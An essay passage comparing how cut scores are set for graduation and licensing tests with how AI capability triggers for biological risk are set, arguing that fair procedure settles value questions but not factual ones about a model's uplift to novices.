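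Suppose a state announces how it will set the cut score for its high school graduation test, trains a representative panel and applies the score to every pupil, but a third of its schools never taught the algebra on the test. The steps were fair, yet pupils at those schools lose their diplomas because they were not taught that algebra. Rogers and Ricker list a criterion that Ronald Berk proposed in 1986 to prevent this. Under it, panelists should know what teaching the examinees received, and the cut score should change if pupils had no chance to learn the material. A reviewer who checked only whether the organisers followed their plan could miss the problem.

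An AI trigger can stop a developer from selling a product, so the developer is the one who would ask for a fair procedure. It could reasonably demand advance notice of the rule, the same test as its competitors and a chance to reply. The people who would be harmed if the trigger were set too high have no product under review and may never hear of the decision. The procedure could treat every developer fairly and still expose those people to a risk they would have rejected. Patients are in a similar position when a board licenses doctors, which is one reason to let outsiders help decide how much risk is too much.

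### When fair process is most of what people can have

The best case for relying on procedure starts from a disagreement about values. Reasonable people weigh wrong passes and wrong failures differently, and no measurement will bring them to agree, but the board has to choose a number. In an election, only the votes make a candidate the rightful winner, so a fair count justifies the result, and the losing side can accept it without thinking the voters chose well. An examinee who fails by one point might similarly accept a cut score that a suitable panel recommended under published rules and that a board adopted for stated reasons.

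Fair procedure also makes it harder for a board to choose a cut score that favours its friends, and it leaves reasons that critics can dispute and successors can revise. For a decision such as how much mathematics a school leaver should know, it is hard to see what else could be the main justification.

A trigger that guards against physical harm is only partly like this. A fair process may be the best available way to decide how many extra deaths or how much added risk a society should accept, because that is a question of values. But how many novices out of 100 could make a virus with the help of a model that scores 66 is a question of fact, although nobody knows the answer. For that question, a criminal trial is a better comparison than an election, because a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

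Licensing tests for pilots and pharmacists also combine both kinds of question, but their boards can learn from experience, because hundreds of new licensees start work each year and employers report some of their mistakes. People who set a trigger to guard against a catastrophe have far less to learn from. Suppose a badly chosen trigger leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster each year and a well-chosen one leaves 0.1 percent. Ten years without a disaster would be 90 percent likely under the bad trigger and 99 percent likely under the good one, so that record would hardly help anyone tell the two triggers apart.

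A lack of evidence from outcomes does not make a well-run panel any better at predicting what novices can do in a laboratory, so it is not a reason to trust the procedure more, even though people can inspect the procedure. Repeating the laboratory trials with each new generation of models would show more, because the trials count successes on safe stand-in tasks and nobody has to wait for an attack.
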